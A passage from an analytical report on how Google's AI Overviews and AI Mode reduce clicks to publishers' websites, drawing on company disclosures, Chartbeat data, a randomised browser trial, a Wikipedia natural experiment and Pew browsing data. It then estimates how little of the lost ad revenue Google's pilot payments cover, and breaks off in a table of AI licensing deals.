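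### Losses that companies have disclosed

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag, told analysts on 6 November 2026 that its organic Google referrals had fallen by about 37% in the third quarter, after falling about 23% a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*). Together, the two declines left referrals at about 49% of their level in the third quarter of 2024.

Ziff Davis's chief executive, Vivek Shah, also said that the company's content had appeared about 2.7 billion times in AI Overviews and AI Mode, close to ten times the number of clicks it received from Google Search. Southern's *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (2026) also reports this comparison. The comparison does not measure lost visits, because many users who saw those links would have ignored an ordinary link too.

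People Inc., which publishes People, Allrecipes and Investopedia, reported 1.61 billion sessions on its 19 main sites in the third quarter of 2026, down 26% from 2.17 billion a year earlier. The company mainly blamed "AI-oriented search and content discovery experiences", according to Rijo's *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (2026). Its traffic from Google Search fell by 70% in two years, according to 久遠's *People Inc.、検索流入70%減でも増収 非セッション型収益が全体の43%に* (2026), published on the Japanese trade site Media Innovation. 久遠 also reports that 90% of relevant searches had an AI Overview. Rijo gives the company's figure for AI Overview "penetration" as 82%, which may be a different measure.

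Google Search probably doesn't explain all of the 26% fall in sessions. Its share of People Inc.'s traffic had already fallen from 54% to 24% by November 2025, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. If that share applies to the same 19 sites, losing every remaining visit from Google Search would have cut sessions by only 24%, so other sources must have declined too, perhaps including Google Discover, the feed of recommended articles in Google's mobile apps. Neil Vogel, the chief executive, still considered the exchange with Google worthwhile in August, according to Tobitt's *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'* (2026).

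USA TODAY Co., formerly Gannett, had 161 million monthly unique visitors from all sources in the third quarter, down 14% from 187 million. The company attributed a fall in its search-dependent advertising in the same quarter to fewer search referrals, the loss of an advertising partner, and a new Google policy against sites that interfere with the browser's back button.

DMG Media, the owner of the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025 and blamed AI Overviews, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The 89% figure is the worst case, so the company's total search traffic may have fallen far less.

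Other publishers have described losses without giving comparable figures. The Verge's publisher linked its decline to AI Overviews but did not quantify it, and Penske Media alleges lost traffic in its lawsuit against Google. Axios co-founder VandeHei wrote in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* (2026) that Google had "basically stopped sending people to websites". That overstates even the worst industry data, but it is close to accurate for a few small sites. Michigan Public reported that the travel blog The Planet D lost 90% of its traffic after AI Overviews arrived, and then shut down.

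### Measurements across many sites

Chartbeat, whose software counts pageviews for publishers, has the broadest data. Google Search referrals to hundreds of its clients fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's rate of decline, according to *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). If referrals kept falling at that rate, they would halve in about 16 months, so the AOP's projection may be too mild, even though its method is weak.

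Chartbeat's earlier report, *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026), found that pageviews from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, and those from Google Discover by 16%. Average weekly pageviews from all sources were only 6% lower in 2025 than in 2024, as more readers came through "dark social" (emails, apps and private messages that leave no record of the visit's source) and opened more pages from within the same site. A publisher that loses a third of its search traffic can therefore lose a much smaller share of its ad impressions.

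*Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports Chartbeat data from more than 2,500 sites, which the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism used in its annual trends report. Google Search referrals fell by 33% worldwide and 38% in the United States in the year to November 2025, but worldwide they were only 21% below their May 2023 level. The worldwide figures imply that referrals were about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023 (0.79 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.18). The American presidential election took place that month, so part of the 33% fall is probably a return from unusually high traffic. This does not explain the 40% fall to July 2026, which is measured from an ordinary summer to a month with a football World Cup.

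The institute also surveyed 280 media leaders, who expected search traffic to fall by a further 43% over three years. About a fifth of them expected to lose more than 75%.

Small sites have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Chartbeat groups its clients by daily pageviews and labels the declines below "YoY" (year on year), but Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports the same percentages as losses over two years. The last column shows the yearly rate if the losses took two years.

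| Size of site | Average daily pageviews | Fall in search traffic | Yearly fall if the period was two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 to 10,000 | 60% | 37% |
| Medium | 10,000 to 100,000 | 47% | 27% |
| Large | More than 100,000 | 22% | 12% |

An estimate of a small site's annual loss should allow for both readings. "Search" in this breakdown also includes Discover, so the loss from ordinary search results could be larger.

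Google Discover shows articles to people who have not searched for anything, so counting it as search traffic can hide a decline in visits from search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* relayed figures for 565 American and British news sites, where search and Discover together supplied 19% of referrals in July 2025, up from 15.5% in January 2019. But NewzDash, a firm that tracks news in search, found that ordinary web search had shrunk from 51% to 27% of Google's traffic to news publishers in two years, while Discover grew from 37% to 67.5%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Traffic To News Publishers Drops From 51% To 27%* (2025). If the total from Google stayed level, visits from ordinary search nearly halved.

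Similarweb's estimates also show large losses, some of which began well before AI Overviews. Organic search traffic to Business Insider fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Claremont McKenna College, and traffic to HuffPost fell by just over half in three years. AI Overviews existed for only the last year of that period.

Similarweb also estimated that zero-click searches rose from 56% to nearly 69% by May 2025, while site visits fell from more than 2.3 billion to under 1.7 billion in a year, according to EMARKETER's *Google revives publisher ad tech as AI dings referral traffic*. If the number of searches held constant, the share that led to a click fell from 44% to 31%, a drop of 30%, which is close to the drop of about 26% in visits. EMARKETER does not specify which searches or sites these numbers cover. *A 2026 study of search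 behavior* (Kalau, 2026) gives a 2026 figure of 68% for Google searches and links to the research firm SparkToro. The two percentages come from different firms, so their similarity does not show that zero-click searching has levelled off.

### Google Search's share of publisher traffic

Search's share of pageviews ranged from 12% in North America to 46% in Africa in the third quarter of 2026, according to Chartbeat data reported by Rijo (2026) in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*. Available figures for large American companies are well above 12%, but they are older or use other measures, such as the share of advertising revenue that PPC Land reported for Ziff Davis.

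| Sites | Date | Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American publishers | Third quarter 2026 | Pageviews from search | 12% | Rijo |
| African publishers | Third quarter 2026 | Pageviews from search | 46% | Rijo |
| People Inc. | November 2025 | Traffic from Google Search | 24% | Digiday |
| Ziff Davis | August 2025 | Advertising revenue on its own sites that came from search | about 40% | PPC Land |
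| New York Times | Undated Similarweb estimate | Traffic from Google Search | 35.5% | Abu-Fadel |

Chartbeat counts Discover as search in its breakdown by site size. If its regional search figures also include Discover, ordinary search supplies less than 12% of North American pageviews.

Shares of pageviews also understate how many readers search brings in. If someone arrives from Google and then opens a second article, Chartbeat counts one pageview from search and one from within the site. Internal pageviews make up about 41% of the total at news and media sites. Leaving them out raises search's share in North America from 12% of pageviews to about 20% of arrivals (12 ÷ 59). The higher figure is better for estimating lost advertising, because a visitor who never arrives doesn't see the ads on the second page either.

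None of these sources gives Google's share by site size. Chartbeat breaks down only the losses by size, so an estimate for a small blog has to assume a share.

Southern cautions in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (2026) that a falling search share doesn't necessarily mean falling search traffic. North America's search share fell from 21% to 12% in a year, which could happen to a site with no loss of search visits if all its other traffic doubled. But Chartbeat reports that total traffic in its network stayed steady, and with a steady total, the drop in share means 43% fewer pageviews from search.

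### What before-and-after records can establish

Traffic logs are good evidence that publishers lost visits but weaker evidence that AI answers were the cause. While AI answers spread, Google also changes its rankings, the news changes, and readers move to video apps and chatbots. Google disputes that AI answers have reduced overall clicks.

Chatbots may explain part of small sites' loss of traffic. In research summarised by UCLA Anderson Review, page loads at some 4.5 million generally small sites fell by 41.8% after people adopted chatbots and similar language models, but did not fall significantly at the 500 largest sites. Some readers who no longer reach a small site through Google may therefore have asked ChatGPT instead. Chatbots send few readers back to sites, supplying less than 1% of pageviews in Chartbeat's network.

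Some of the decline also has older causes. *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026) argues that AI is not the root cause, because direct visits and searches for publishers by name had been falling for some time. But *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports newer Chartbeat data in which direct traffic grew as search traffic declined. Across the top million websites, SparkToro found 12.2% fewer visits than in 2022 despite 24% more web users. *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users* (Rijo, 2026) lists apps, AI answers, a 2022 baseline raised by the pandemic and a revised count of users as possible explanations.

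The organisations that publish the figures have interests in the matter. The AOP and Digital Content Next represent publishers that want payment or regulation, and an executive whose audience is shrinking may prefer to blame Google. Chartbeat advises publishers in its report to keep readers on their sites, and it sells tools for doing so. These interests are more likely to affect which numbers the organisations publicise and which causes they name than the counts themselves. Reeves acknowledged to The Media Leader that AI was not the only cause of a fall in publishers' revenue in early 2026.

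Comparing sites over a short period reduces some of these problems but not all. The search consultant Glenn Gabe examined five French sites before and after AI Overviews appeared. Daily clicks fell from about 750 to 400 at one site and from about 80 to 25 at another, while two of the five held steady, according to Rijo (2026) in *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400*. The steady sites may still have missed out on clicks they would otherwise have gained, because growth in searches on their subjects could have offset a lower click-through rate.

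## Experiments and browsing studies on clicks

An experiment can separate the effect of AI Overviews from other possible causes of falling traffic by hiding Overviews from some people and comparing that group with similar people who still see them.

### A randomised trial with a browser extension

In January and February 2026, Agarwal and Sen ran such an experiment for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in desktop Chrome and had them install an extension for two weeks. They randomly assigned 396 people to ordinary Google Search and 374 to a version in which the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 got AI Mode for every search. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

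Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. The table compares the first two groups, counting only clicks on unpaid links to other websites.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, where Google produced an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click share of those searches | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, where Google produced none | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

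Overviews therefore cut clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared. The third row is a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The two groups' clicks there did not differ significantly. A revision in June put the loss at 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

The April draft gives standard errors for each person's total clicks, which allow a rough range for the effect of Overviews. People who saw Overviews made about 16 clicks from the affected searches in two weeks, and those who didn't see them made 7.6 more (95% interval 3.6 to 11.5). If the 16 is treated as exact, Overviews removed an estimated 32% of clicks, with a range of 18% to 42%. The central estimate is below 38% because the group without Overviews made slightly fewer searches of this kind, which may be chance.

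Almost all of the loss came from searches with the Overview at the top of the page, where people made 0.32 clicks with it and 0.60 without it. Overviews further down made no measurable difference. However, Google chooses the position, so searches with the Overview at the top may differ from the others. The revised paper also reports that the researchers swapped the groups after two weeks. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* describes how clicks then fell among people who began to see Overviews and rose among those who stopped.

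People in the AI Mode group made only 0.36 clicks per search. Many of them removed the extension or found a way around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat that result as exploratory.

The trial covered only desktop users who agreed to have their browsing recorded, and the results could differ on phones. It had fewer participants than the roughly 1,500 planned in its registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*. The smaller sample makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them.

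### Wikipedia and the American roll-out

Google made Overviews a default part of Search in the United States in May 2024 but did not bring them to the European Union until early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses the delay as a natural experiment. It compares search visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, from December 2023 to December 2024. In this difference-in-differences design, the change in German or French traffic is used to estimate how English traffic would have changed without Overviews.

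| Comparison | Matched articles | Fall in English search visits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With German | 499,927 | 5.45% | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| With French | 530,873 | 4.82% | 2.2% to 7.3% |

(The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.)

These percentages are much smaller than those in the browser trial, mainly because they average over all search visits to English Wikipedia, while the trial's figures cover only searches with an Overview. Only about 40% of the edition's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed Overviews there for a minority of searches. If the whole effect fell on American readers, they made about 13% fewer search visits. Wikipedia may also differ from other sites because it ranks high in ordinary results and Overviews often cite it.

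The design assumes that English, German and French traffic would have followed parallel trends without Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant drift before May 2024, but their result holds only under moderate departures from that assumption. It stays below zero with later departures of up to 40% of the largest earlier one for German, or 35% for French. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, and the estimate has changed between versions. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, cite a fall of about 15% from an earlier version of Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's paper. The current version's comparison with Japanese gives a fall of 16.5%, but it covers a shorter period and a less similar readership.

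### What Pew recorded

The Pew Research Center, an American research institute, published the best-known browsing study in July 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), by Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, describes the method. Software on the devices of 900 American adults recorded their browsing in March 2025, including 68,879 distinct Google searches. About 18% of these searches produced an Overview.

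| Share of visits to a results page | With an Overview | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Click on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Click on a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| End of the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% figure may be slightly low because the researchers matched only the first three sources in each Overview. The browser trial also suggests that links inside Overviews bring little traffic. In an article on their results, Agarwal and Sen reported that these links received about 8% of all clicks.

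Pew's study was observational, and Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. They used a regression to control for each person's habits, the length of the query and whether it was phrased as a question. For short keyword searches, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an Overview appeared, and the gap narrowed as queries grew longer.

Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". One weakness is that the researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so they must have misjudged whether some people saw an Overview. If those mistakes were random, they would have made the gap look smaller than it was.

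### Why comparing two kinds of query can mislead

Google is much more likely to show an Overview when a search is phrased as a question. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the rest. A snippet may satisfy someone who asks when the next full moon is, while someone who types the name of a bank wants to open its website. If 30% of the first kind of search and 80% of the second led to a click before Overviews existed, a comparison of the two would show a large gap even if Overviews had no effect.

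The bias can be small in some samples. In the browser trial's control group, searches with Overviews had 40% fewer clicks than searches without them (0.38 versus 0.63), close to the experimental result of 38%, though nobody could have known this without the experiment.

Comparisons over time have a related problem, because Google keeps changing which searches get an Overview. Seer Interactive (2026), a marketing agency, found that the click-through rate on queries without an Overview rose from 2.8% in January 2025 to 3.8% in February 2026. People may have become more likely to click, but the average would also rise if Google had added Overviews to queries that rarely drew clicks, since those queries would no longer be included in it.

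This calls for caution with the largest industry figures. PPC Land reports that Ahrefs, a search software firm, used 300,000 keywords to estimate the loss of clicks for top-ranking pages. Its estimate was 34.5% in April 2025 and 58% in February 2026. Seer analysed 42 client organisations and found that, on queries with Overviews, the click-through rate fell by 61% for organic links and 68% for paid links between June 2024 and September 2025. Agarwal and Sen, however, found no change in clicks on paid links. Their estimate is imprecise, but the contrast suggests that Seer's figures include more than the effect of Overviews.

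### From a click-through rate to a site's visits

A 50% fall in click-through rate on searches with an Overview does not mean that a site loses half its search traffic. The loss depends on how much of the traffic came from those searches:

fall in search visits = share of former visits from affected searches × fall in their click-through rate

Suppose Google shows a site's links 100,000 times a month, 40,000 of them on results pages that now include an Overview, and the click-through rate on those pages halves. The table shows the result for three sites that each started with 3,000 visits.

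| Former rate, affected searches | Former rate, other searches | Visits afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 2,400 | 20% |
| 1.5% | 4% | 2,700 | 10% |
| 4.5% | 2% | 2,100 | 30% |

In the first row, the affected searches supplied 1,200 of the 3,000 visits (40%), and the site loses half of those. Multiplying 40% by 50% gives the correct loss there only because both groups of searches had the same click-through rate. In the second row, people already rarely clicked through from the affected searches, so the site loses half as much as in the first row.

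The same calculation for the browser trial gives 42% × 38%, or about 16% of all clicks. The recorded difference across all searches was 19%, partly because clicks also differed slightly on searches without Overviews. A site's loss depends on its subject. In the revised trial, Overviews appeared on 53% of searches for information but on only 6% of searches aimed at a purchase or similar action. A site of how-to guides that got all its visits from searches for information would lose about 21% of them if Overviews reduced its clicks by 40% on affected searches. These calculations assume the number of searches stays the same, an assumption Google disputes.

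### Google's claim that total clicks are stable

On 6 August 2025, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, responded to the reports of falling traffic. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) wrote that total organic clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", after which the user does not quickly return to the results. Reid blamed contrary reports on flawed methods, isolated examples and declines that began before the AI features. The post gave no click totals and no breakdown by country or type of site, so outsiders could not check these claims.

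Reid's claim about total clicks could be true even if Overviews reduce clicks per search, because people may search more. At the trial's rates of 0.64 clicks per search without Overviews and 0.52 with them, 23% more searches would keep the total unchanged. Publishers would still be worse off because of Overviews if most of that growth would have happened anyway. Reid also acknowledged that traffic was moving from some sites to others, including forums, videos and podcasts, so a stable total is compatible with the losses Chartbeat recorded among publishers.

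According to MediaPost, Google claimed in May 2025 that Overviews had increased use of its search engine by over 10% in the United States and India for the types of query that show them. Such queries would have to increase by about 60% to make up for 38% fewer clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen found no significant effect on the number of searches, although their sample was too small to rule out a rise of 10%. Each person's total clicks, including those from any extra searches, were still lower with Overviews. However, two weeks may be too short for habits to change.

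The evidence on click quality is less favourable to Google. In an April 2026 interview summarised in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid said that Overviews mostly reduce "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, sees a fact and leaves. If so, the people whose Overviews were hidden should have made more of these clicks. In both groups of the revised trial, about four in ten clicks led back to the results page and around 18% of visits ended within ten seconds. Time on the site did not differ measurably, and the groups rated their satisfaction with Search about equally.

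Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the experiment refutes Google's main defence. The experiment weakens the claim about bounce clicks, but a trial of about a thousand people cannot show whether total clicks worldwide rose or fell.

### The click data Google released in December 2026

In June, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (Google, 2026) announced Google's first AI reports in Search Console, which showed impressions but not clicks. In July, Google's Nick Fox said that AI features sent billions of clicks to websites every week. *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (Southern, 2026) noted that nobody outside the company could check this. Google has long said that Search as a whole sends billions of clicks a day. If "billions" meant the same number in both statements, AI features would supply one in seven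 of those clicks.

On 1 December, Google began showing site owners their clicks and click-through rates from AI features. Schwartz (2026) reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that, according to Google, half of the sites with daily impressions in those features had a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. This statistic gives a small blog the same weight as a national newspaper.

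Early independent checks of click-through rates are mixed. Southern's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (2026) reports that combined figure for ten sites, comparing Google's AI features with web search. Wilson-Beales's *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* (2026) also found lower rates from AI features on most of the sites examined. Schwartz's *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (2026) describes site owners who reported worse, similar and better rates from AI features than from web search.

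The mix of pages explains some of the disagreement. Southern (2026) reports in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages* that AI features had a lower click-through rate than ordinary search across a whole site, but a higher rate on the same pages for every page type except homepages. Both results can hold if AI features more often show pages that attract few clicks anywhere. Ordinary search also includes people who type a site's name and click its homepage, which raises its average.

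None of these rates measures lost visits. Search Console counts clicks on links in an Overview, but it can't count the clicks that ordinary results would have received without the Overview. Wilson-Beales makes the same point about displaced traffic. A site can't measure the loss by withdrawing from the AI features either, because Google can still show an Overview built from other sites' pages. One site that withdrew estimated that AI features had supplied 21% of its clicks, according to Southern's *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (2026). That figure covers only the visits the features sent, and the site may have had more visits before Overviews existed.

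## The payments set against estimated lost ad revenue

News reports have mentioned the pilot's small payments alongside the fall in search traffic, but they haven't calculated how much of the lost ad revenue the payments cover. An exact figure would require a participant's accounts, which no participant has published. The estimates below are this report's own calculations for hypothetical sites, based on published figures.

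### The coverage formula

A rough comparison needs three quantities:

- *s*, the share of a site's ad revenue that came from Google Search visits before AI answers reduced them
- *d*, the fraction of those visits that the site has lost to AI answers
- *p*, the payment share

If every search visit brings in the same ad revenue, the site loses sd of its former revenue and keeps 1 − sd. The payment share relates to the revenue the site has now, so the payment equals p(1 − sd) of former revenue. Dividing the payment by the loss gives the part of the loss that it covers:

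coverage = p(1 − sd) ÷ sd

Suppose a site used to earn $500,000 a year from advertising, 40% of it from search visits, and has a payment share of 0.1%.

| | 10% of search visits lost | 33% of search visits lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lost ad revenue | $20,000 (4%) | $66,000 (13.2%) |
| Remaining ad revenue | $480,000 | $434,000 |
| Pilot payment | $480 | $434 |
| Part of the loss covered | 2.4% | 0.7% |

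These coverage figures are upper limits for the small and midsize sites in The Information's report, because their payment shares were below 0.1%.

The payment equals the loss when sd = p ÷ (1 + p), which is about 0.1% of former revenue. For this site, the payment would make up for losing 0.25% of its search visits, or about 250 of every 100,000.

### Low, middle and high cases

The best available figure for s comes from Ziff Davis, which got 40% of the advertising revenue on its own sites from search as of August 2025, according to PPC Land. That figure covers all search engines, so Google's share is slightly smaller. Most other published figures measure traffic instead of revenue. The low case uses 20%, roughly the share of arrivals at North American publishers that came from search in Chartbeat's data.

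For d, the low case uses the 5% fall that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated for English Wikipedia. The middle case uses the 19% difference in clicks across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's browser trial. The high case uses the 37% fall in Google referrals that Ziff Davis disclosed in November, according to Rijo, and treats all of it as caused by AI answers. That fall began around the time the company gave its 40% figure, so the two numbers fit together well.

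| Case | s | d | Lost ad revenue | Part covered if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 5% | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| Middle | 40% | 19% | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| High | 40% | 37% | 14.8% | 0.6% |

Chartbeat's 40% fall in referrals across hundreds of publishers, which Abu-Fadel reported, would give almost the same result as the high case.

The value of s, search's share of pageviews, must come from before the loss. In North America, multiplying the 43% fall in pageviews from search by search's old share of 21% gives a loss of 9% of all pageviews. Using the new share of 12% gives only 5%, which is too low because the new share already reflects the lost visits.

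Coverage is roughly p ÷ sd when the loss is small, so it doubles if the payment share p doubles and halves if either s or d doubles. The payment share is the least certain of the three. In the middle case, the payment would cover 3.6% of the loss if the true share were 0.3%, and 0.12% if it were 0.01%.

These payments cover only a minority of the loss, and that conclusion does not depend on the exact values. At 2.2%, the lower end of the Wikipedia study's range, and a search share of only 12%, a payment share of 0.1% would still cover just 38% of the loss. Such a payment would cover the full loss only for a site that AI answers had barely affected.

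Data on advertising space allow a partial check without s or d. Index Exchange, a marketplace where publishers sell advertising, analysed 1,200 publishers and found that the number of chances to show an ad fell by 40% to 50% at health and nutrition sites during 2025, but by only 7% in news, according to PPC Land. If revenue fell in proportion, a payment share of 0.1% would cover 0.10% to 0.15% of the loss at health and nutrition sites and 1.3% in news. These declines include traffic lost from all sources and for all reasons.

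### What the higher earners would need

At 100% coverage, a payment would equal sd ÷ (1 − sd) of a site's ad revenue and fully offset the loss. Dividing a payment by that share gives the break-even ad revenue. The payment would exceed the loss only for sites with less ad revenue than that.

The table applies this to the top earner's reported $1 million a year and to the recent entrant's rate of $165,000 a year, assuming the entrant earned $55,000 in four months.

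| Case | Payment share needed | Ad revenue at which $1 million is enough | Ad revenue at which $165,000 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0% | $99 million | $16 million |
| Middle | 8.2% | $12 million | $2.0 million |
| High | 17.4% | $5.8 million | $0.95 million |

The top earner's position in this table is unknown because nobody has reported its revenue. If its ad revenue were $5 million, the payment would exceed the loss in all three cases. At $50 million, the payment would be about twice the loss in the low case but a quarter of it in the middle case. Both revenue figures are compatible with The Information's description of the money as a bigger slice of this publisher's revenue.

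The recent entrant's payments probably fall short of its estimated lost ad revenue in the middle and high cases, which put the loss at 8% and 17% of ad revenue. It described the payments as a small part of its business, and it would be unlikely to say that about amounts that large unless it earns most of its money from something other than ads.

### How well the assumptions hold

The formula assumes that the visits a site lost were worth as much as the search visits it kept. People Inc.'s results raise doubts about this. Rijo reports that the company's digital advertising revenue fell 8% in the third quarter of 2026, while sessions on its main sites fell 26%. If all the revenue came from those sites, advertising revenue per session rose by about 24% (0.92 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.24).

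One explanation is that the lost visits were worth little. If they brought in 31% as much as an average visit (8 ÷ 26), and the same were true for the site in the middle case, its loss would shrink from 7.6% to 2.3% of revenue, and the payment would cover about 4% of that loss. Another explanation is that the company sold its remaining advertising space at higher prices. In that case, ads on the missing visits would also have sold at those prices, so the loss is larger than the fall in revenue suggests.

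Tobitt (2026), in *'First tremors' of AI earthquake showing in digital revenue hit*, reports that display advertising was the biggest growth area among publishers surveyed by the AOP. A site whose ad revenue grew can still have lost revenue, because the loss is measured against what it would have earned if the visits had continued, and last year's revenue is only a rough estimate of that.

The formula also leaves out non-advertising income. Ziff Davis earns affiliate commissions, which a shop pays when a reader clicks through from an article and buys something. On its *ZD Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, the company said search engines send the best visitors for this business, and largely blamed lost search traffic for an 18% fall in its technology and shopping revenue. MarketBeat's *Ziff Davis Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* puts the fall in commissions at roughly $25 million. The top earner's $1 million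 would cover about 4% of that, before counting any lost ad revenue.

The effect on subscriptions is harder to judge. Ziff Davis's subscription and licensing revenue was nearly flat in the second quarter of 2026, while its advertising revenue fell by 6%, according to PPC Land. But its health division had 14% fewer subscription customers than a year earlier, though higher revenue per customer made up for some of the loss. The company did not say whether search traffic contributed to the drop in customers. The formula probably understates the cost of a lost visit for a site that sells subscriptions.

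Attributing every lost visit to AI answers overstates the loss, most of all in the high case. If AI answers caused half of Ziff Davis's 37% fall, the loss would be 7.4% of ad revenue, close to the middle case, and the payment would cover 1.3% of it. This problem affects the low and middle values of d less, because they come from studies designed to isolate the effect of AI Overviews. However, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the Wikipedia study's use of referrals as a measure.

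Those two studies may also understate d, because they measure only AI Overviews, while the pilot's payments also cover AI Mode and the Gemini app.

The participants may also differ from the sites behind these numbers. Reeves notes that sites funded by high-volume programmatic advertising, which software sells automatically, depend most on search visitors, and that small publishers are more likely to rely on it. Some could have a search share well above 40%. Even People Inc. once got about 70% of its traffic from Google, a share that fell to about 30% over five years, according to AdExchanger's *People Inc. Says Who Needs Google?*. If a small site got 70% of its ad revenue from search and lost 60% of those visits, the decline that Axios reported for Chartbeat's smallest clients, it would lose 42% of its ad revenue. A payment share of 0.1% would cover 0.14% of that loss.

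Other participants may have lost nothing. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention research that found that AI Overviews increased engagement at Reddit, which Overviews often cite. Any payment to a site that gains visitors from AI answers is extra income rather than compensation for a loss.

Payments and losses may also rise together. A site with many pages that answer factual questions is likely to contribute to more AI answers, and its readers are more likely to find what they need without a click. Sites with very low payment shares may therefore have lost fewer visits than average. Payments and losses don't always match, however, because a site can lose visitors to an Overview built entirely from competitors' pages and earn nothing from it.

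### Whether lost traffic is the right yardstick

Google does not present the pilot as compensation for lost visits. It told Davies and Guaglione that it was testing how to reward high-quality content on top of the traffic and tools it already provides. Erickson's June post also discusses the pilot separately from clicks to websites.

The payment rule fits this description. If a gardening blog supplies the advice in a Gemini answer to someone who would never have searched for it, the blog can earn a payment without having lost a visit. A payment could be fair for the contribution and still be far smaller than the site's losses, so a low ratio of payments to losses does not by itself show that Google undervalues the content.

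The payments can also be compared with what Google earns from the answers. Shashi Thakur of Google told reporters that AI Overviews make money at the same rate as ordinary results would for the same queries, according to Search Engine Journal. Suppose the searches that a site helps answer bring Google $10,000 in advertising revenue with or without an Overview. A 5% share of that revenue would pay the site $500, while a 5% share of the increase due to Overviews would pay nothing. Google does not publish its revenue from such searches.

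The content's value to Google could also be measured by removing it. In *Our experiment on the value of European news content*, Google reports that removing such content from Search did not change its Search ad revenue and reduced usage by 0.8%. By this standard, news would deserve almost no payment. But Google ran the test itself, and it measured what news adds to Search ad revenue, not what a page adds to an AI answer.

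Lost revenue is still the right measure of whether the pilot compensates a website for the effects of AI answers. For an owner deciding whether to join, though, staying out does not bring back the lost visits, because Google can use the site's pages in AI answers either way. Even $400 a year is therefore a gain, unless the Program Terms have some other drawback or the owner expects to get a better offer by holding out.

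## Licences, opt-outs and lawsuits open to publishers

A publisher that wants better terms than the pilot's has to negotiate a separate contract, withdraw its pages, or persuade a court or regulator to act.

### Google's paid partnership with news publishers

Google announced what became the News AI pilot programme on 10 December 2025. The first partners included The Guardian, The Washington Post, Der Spiegel and El País. Google began testing AI-written overviews of articles on their Google News pages and experimented with audio briefings. Separately, it arranged for the Associated Press, Yonhap and two other news organisations to supply real-time information for the Gemini app.

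Google pays these partners for display rights and delivery but, unlike OpenAI and Microsoft, did not mention licensing, according to Ponsford in *Google announces AI deals with publishers* (2025). Google also did not disclose how much it pays, according to PPC Land (2025).

The terms may be broader than the announcement suggested. In June 2026, The Information reported that Google was asking publishers in the programme for wide rights over their content, possibly including the right to train AI models on it. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026), which summarised the report, publishers that refuse will eventually lose the annual fee they receive for appearing in Google News, because Google plans to end that older scheme. The Information relied on one unnamed source. In its quoted reply, Google described the programme as a way to explore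 how AI can engage readers, and did not address the rights or the fee.

If the report is right, a publisher that refuses the news partnership loses money it already receives, whereas refusing the AI contribution pilot only means forgoing future payments.

### What other AI companies pay for

Other AI companies have struck larger deals, and some have published pricing models.

| Deal or scheme | Money | What it covers |
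|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology | Current and archived articles, to answer users' questions and improve OpenAI's products |
| Amazon and The New York Times, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Training Amazon's models, and showing summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa |
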